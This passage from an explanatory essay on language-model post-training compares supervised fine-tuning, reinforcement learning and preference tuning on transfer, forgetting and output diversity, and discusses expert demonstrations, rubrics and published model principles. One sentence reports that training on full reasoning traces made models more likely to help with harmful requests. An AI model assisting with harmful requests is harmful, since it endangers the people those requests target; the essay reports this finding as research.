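| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
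| A number game, with the full reasoning | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

The second and third rows compare demonstrations with and without the reasoning on the same problems and answers, a control that the COIG-Writer study of Chinese writing lacked. Including the reasoning led to far more learning that carried over to science and programming. The models probably learned habits such as checking a step and going back when it fails, since even solutions to a simple number game helped. This fits Checkhov's visits to Glasgow, where the physicists learned most from how he worked. But training on the full reasoning improved instruction following less than training on the plain solutions did, and it made models more likely to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues also found that weaker models copied the length of the reasoning without gaining much from it.

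Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage in limiting how much a model forgets. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models on one task at a time and tested them on others. SFT on a stronger model's correct answers made them noticeably worse at the other tasks, while reinforcement learning taught the new task with little loss on the others. The difference arose mainly because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current answers. Models trained with SFT also forgot much less when the researchers collected fresh answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data and trained it on the correct ones.

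*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the amount of forgetting depends on how far the model's replies on the new task move from its original ones, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose a model gives the answer away in 60% of its replies, asks a question in 30% and suggests a picture in 10%, and a program rewards any reply that doesn't give the answer away. The smallest change that always earns the reward keeps the 3:1 ratio of questions to pictures, so 75% of replies ask a question and 25% suggest a picture. Reinforcement learning tends towards this solution. If a tutor's demonstrations all suggest pictures, SFT pushes the model to suggest one every time, which is a much bigger change.

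If pictures are only the tutor's habit, that extra change does no good and may weaken the model's other skills. But if they are part of good teaching, the demonstrations convey something that the program's reward misses, so forgetting less can also mean learning less from the expert. The choice of algorithm doesn't by itself determine how much a model forgets, either. In a small experiment with images of digits, Shenfeld and colleagues designed SFT examples that required the smallest possible change to the model, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) similarly warns that comparisons of forgetting depend on what each method trains the model to reproduce as well as on the method.

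### Preferences, new subjects and variety

Fewer studies have tested how well training on people's preferences carries over to new domains. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), models learned from people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. Another language model compared their summaries with the reference ones. Llama-3.1-8B won 38.3% of the comparisons on news when both SFT and DPO used only Reddit summaries, and 68.5% when the SFT data also included news summaries but the preference data still came only from Reddit. Apparently the model needed demonstrations of news summaries before preferences about Reddit summaries could help much. The pattern was much weaker for questions and answers on engineering and cooking, where the format stayed the same.

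Preference training also has a reputation for making replies more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this through two versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers released every stage of its training. They generated 16 replies to each prompt and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the variety in the original model:

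| Stage | Reasoning version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with checked answers | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38 | 34 |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety during SFT, probably because all its demonstrations came from two other models. The instruction version started from that narrowed SFT model and regained some variety from more diverse demonstrations, then lost much of it again in DPO. The DPO pairs came from language models, many of them by the method of Geng and colleagues, so no expert made the choices. Both demonstrations and comparisons can therefore narrow a model, but *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that SFT can also increase variety if the demonstrations vary more than the model does.

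Losing variety isn't always bad. On creative writing, both versions of Olmo 3 lost 63% of their variety in meaning, yet a language model judged their stories better than the original model's more than 97% of the time. A developer may want one good tutor's demonstrations to narrow a model to that tutor's way of teaching, but the same narrowing would be a loss if the demonstrations came from a profession whose members rightly disagree.

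### What laboratories buy and publish

In 2026 developers are again paying for demonstrations, this time from experts. According to Rutgers, the leading laboratories now buy complex demonstrations of white-collar work, especially in science, law, medicine and academic research, from firms that hire the experts by the hour. Robert Wolfe of Rutgers and Aayushi Dangol of the research organisation foundry10 studied the social media posts of five such firms and their chief executives, and 29 podcasts on which the executives appeared in the second half of 2025. Their study is good evidence of what the sellers hope demonstrations can do, but it doesn't show what the models learn from them.

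Laboratories may still have reason to buy demonstrations, even though doctors now rate a chatbot's replies above other doctors' replies. The laboratories want models that carry out long tasks, not just answer questions. If a model rarely completes such a task acceptably, choosing between its attempts runs into the coverage problem. A record of the whole job could also include the checks and false starts that a finished document leaves out, but only if the firms capture them.

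Experts also supply written criteria, such as the rubrics that OpenAI draws from doctors' reviews. A rubric can serve as a reward, much like a program that checks a mathematics answer, and developers can use one hour of an expert's work to grade many replies. But the rubric omits any part of the expert's standard that the expert did not put into words, which in fiction was a large part.

Published principles are a broader kind of stated criteria. Anthropic uses *Claude's new constitution*, from January 2026, in training. It replaced a list of separate principles with a document that mostly explains why the model should behave in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which organised its guidance around five values. It dropped much of the detailed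 advice on style because more capable models need judgment in situations that the instructions don't cover.

A developer still has to turn principles like these into demonstrations or comparisons for training. A model can produce either, by writing replies that follow the principles or by judging which replies follow them better. The version of Claude that LIMA was tested against had learned partly from comparisons made by a model instead of a person. Such comparisons reflect how the judging model interprets the principles, so they can't convey an expert's unstated preferences unless that model has already learned them elsewhere.

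Both companies therefore rely on the model to have some judgment of its own. A longer list of maxims wouldn't have helped Ryle's chess player, but an explanation of the reasons might help a model that has read millions of examples of people applying such reasons well and badly. If Zhou and colleagues are right about where a model's abilities come from, it learns much of its tacit judgment from this ordinary text, before any expert writes a demonstration or chooses between answers.
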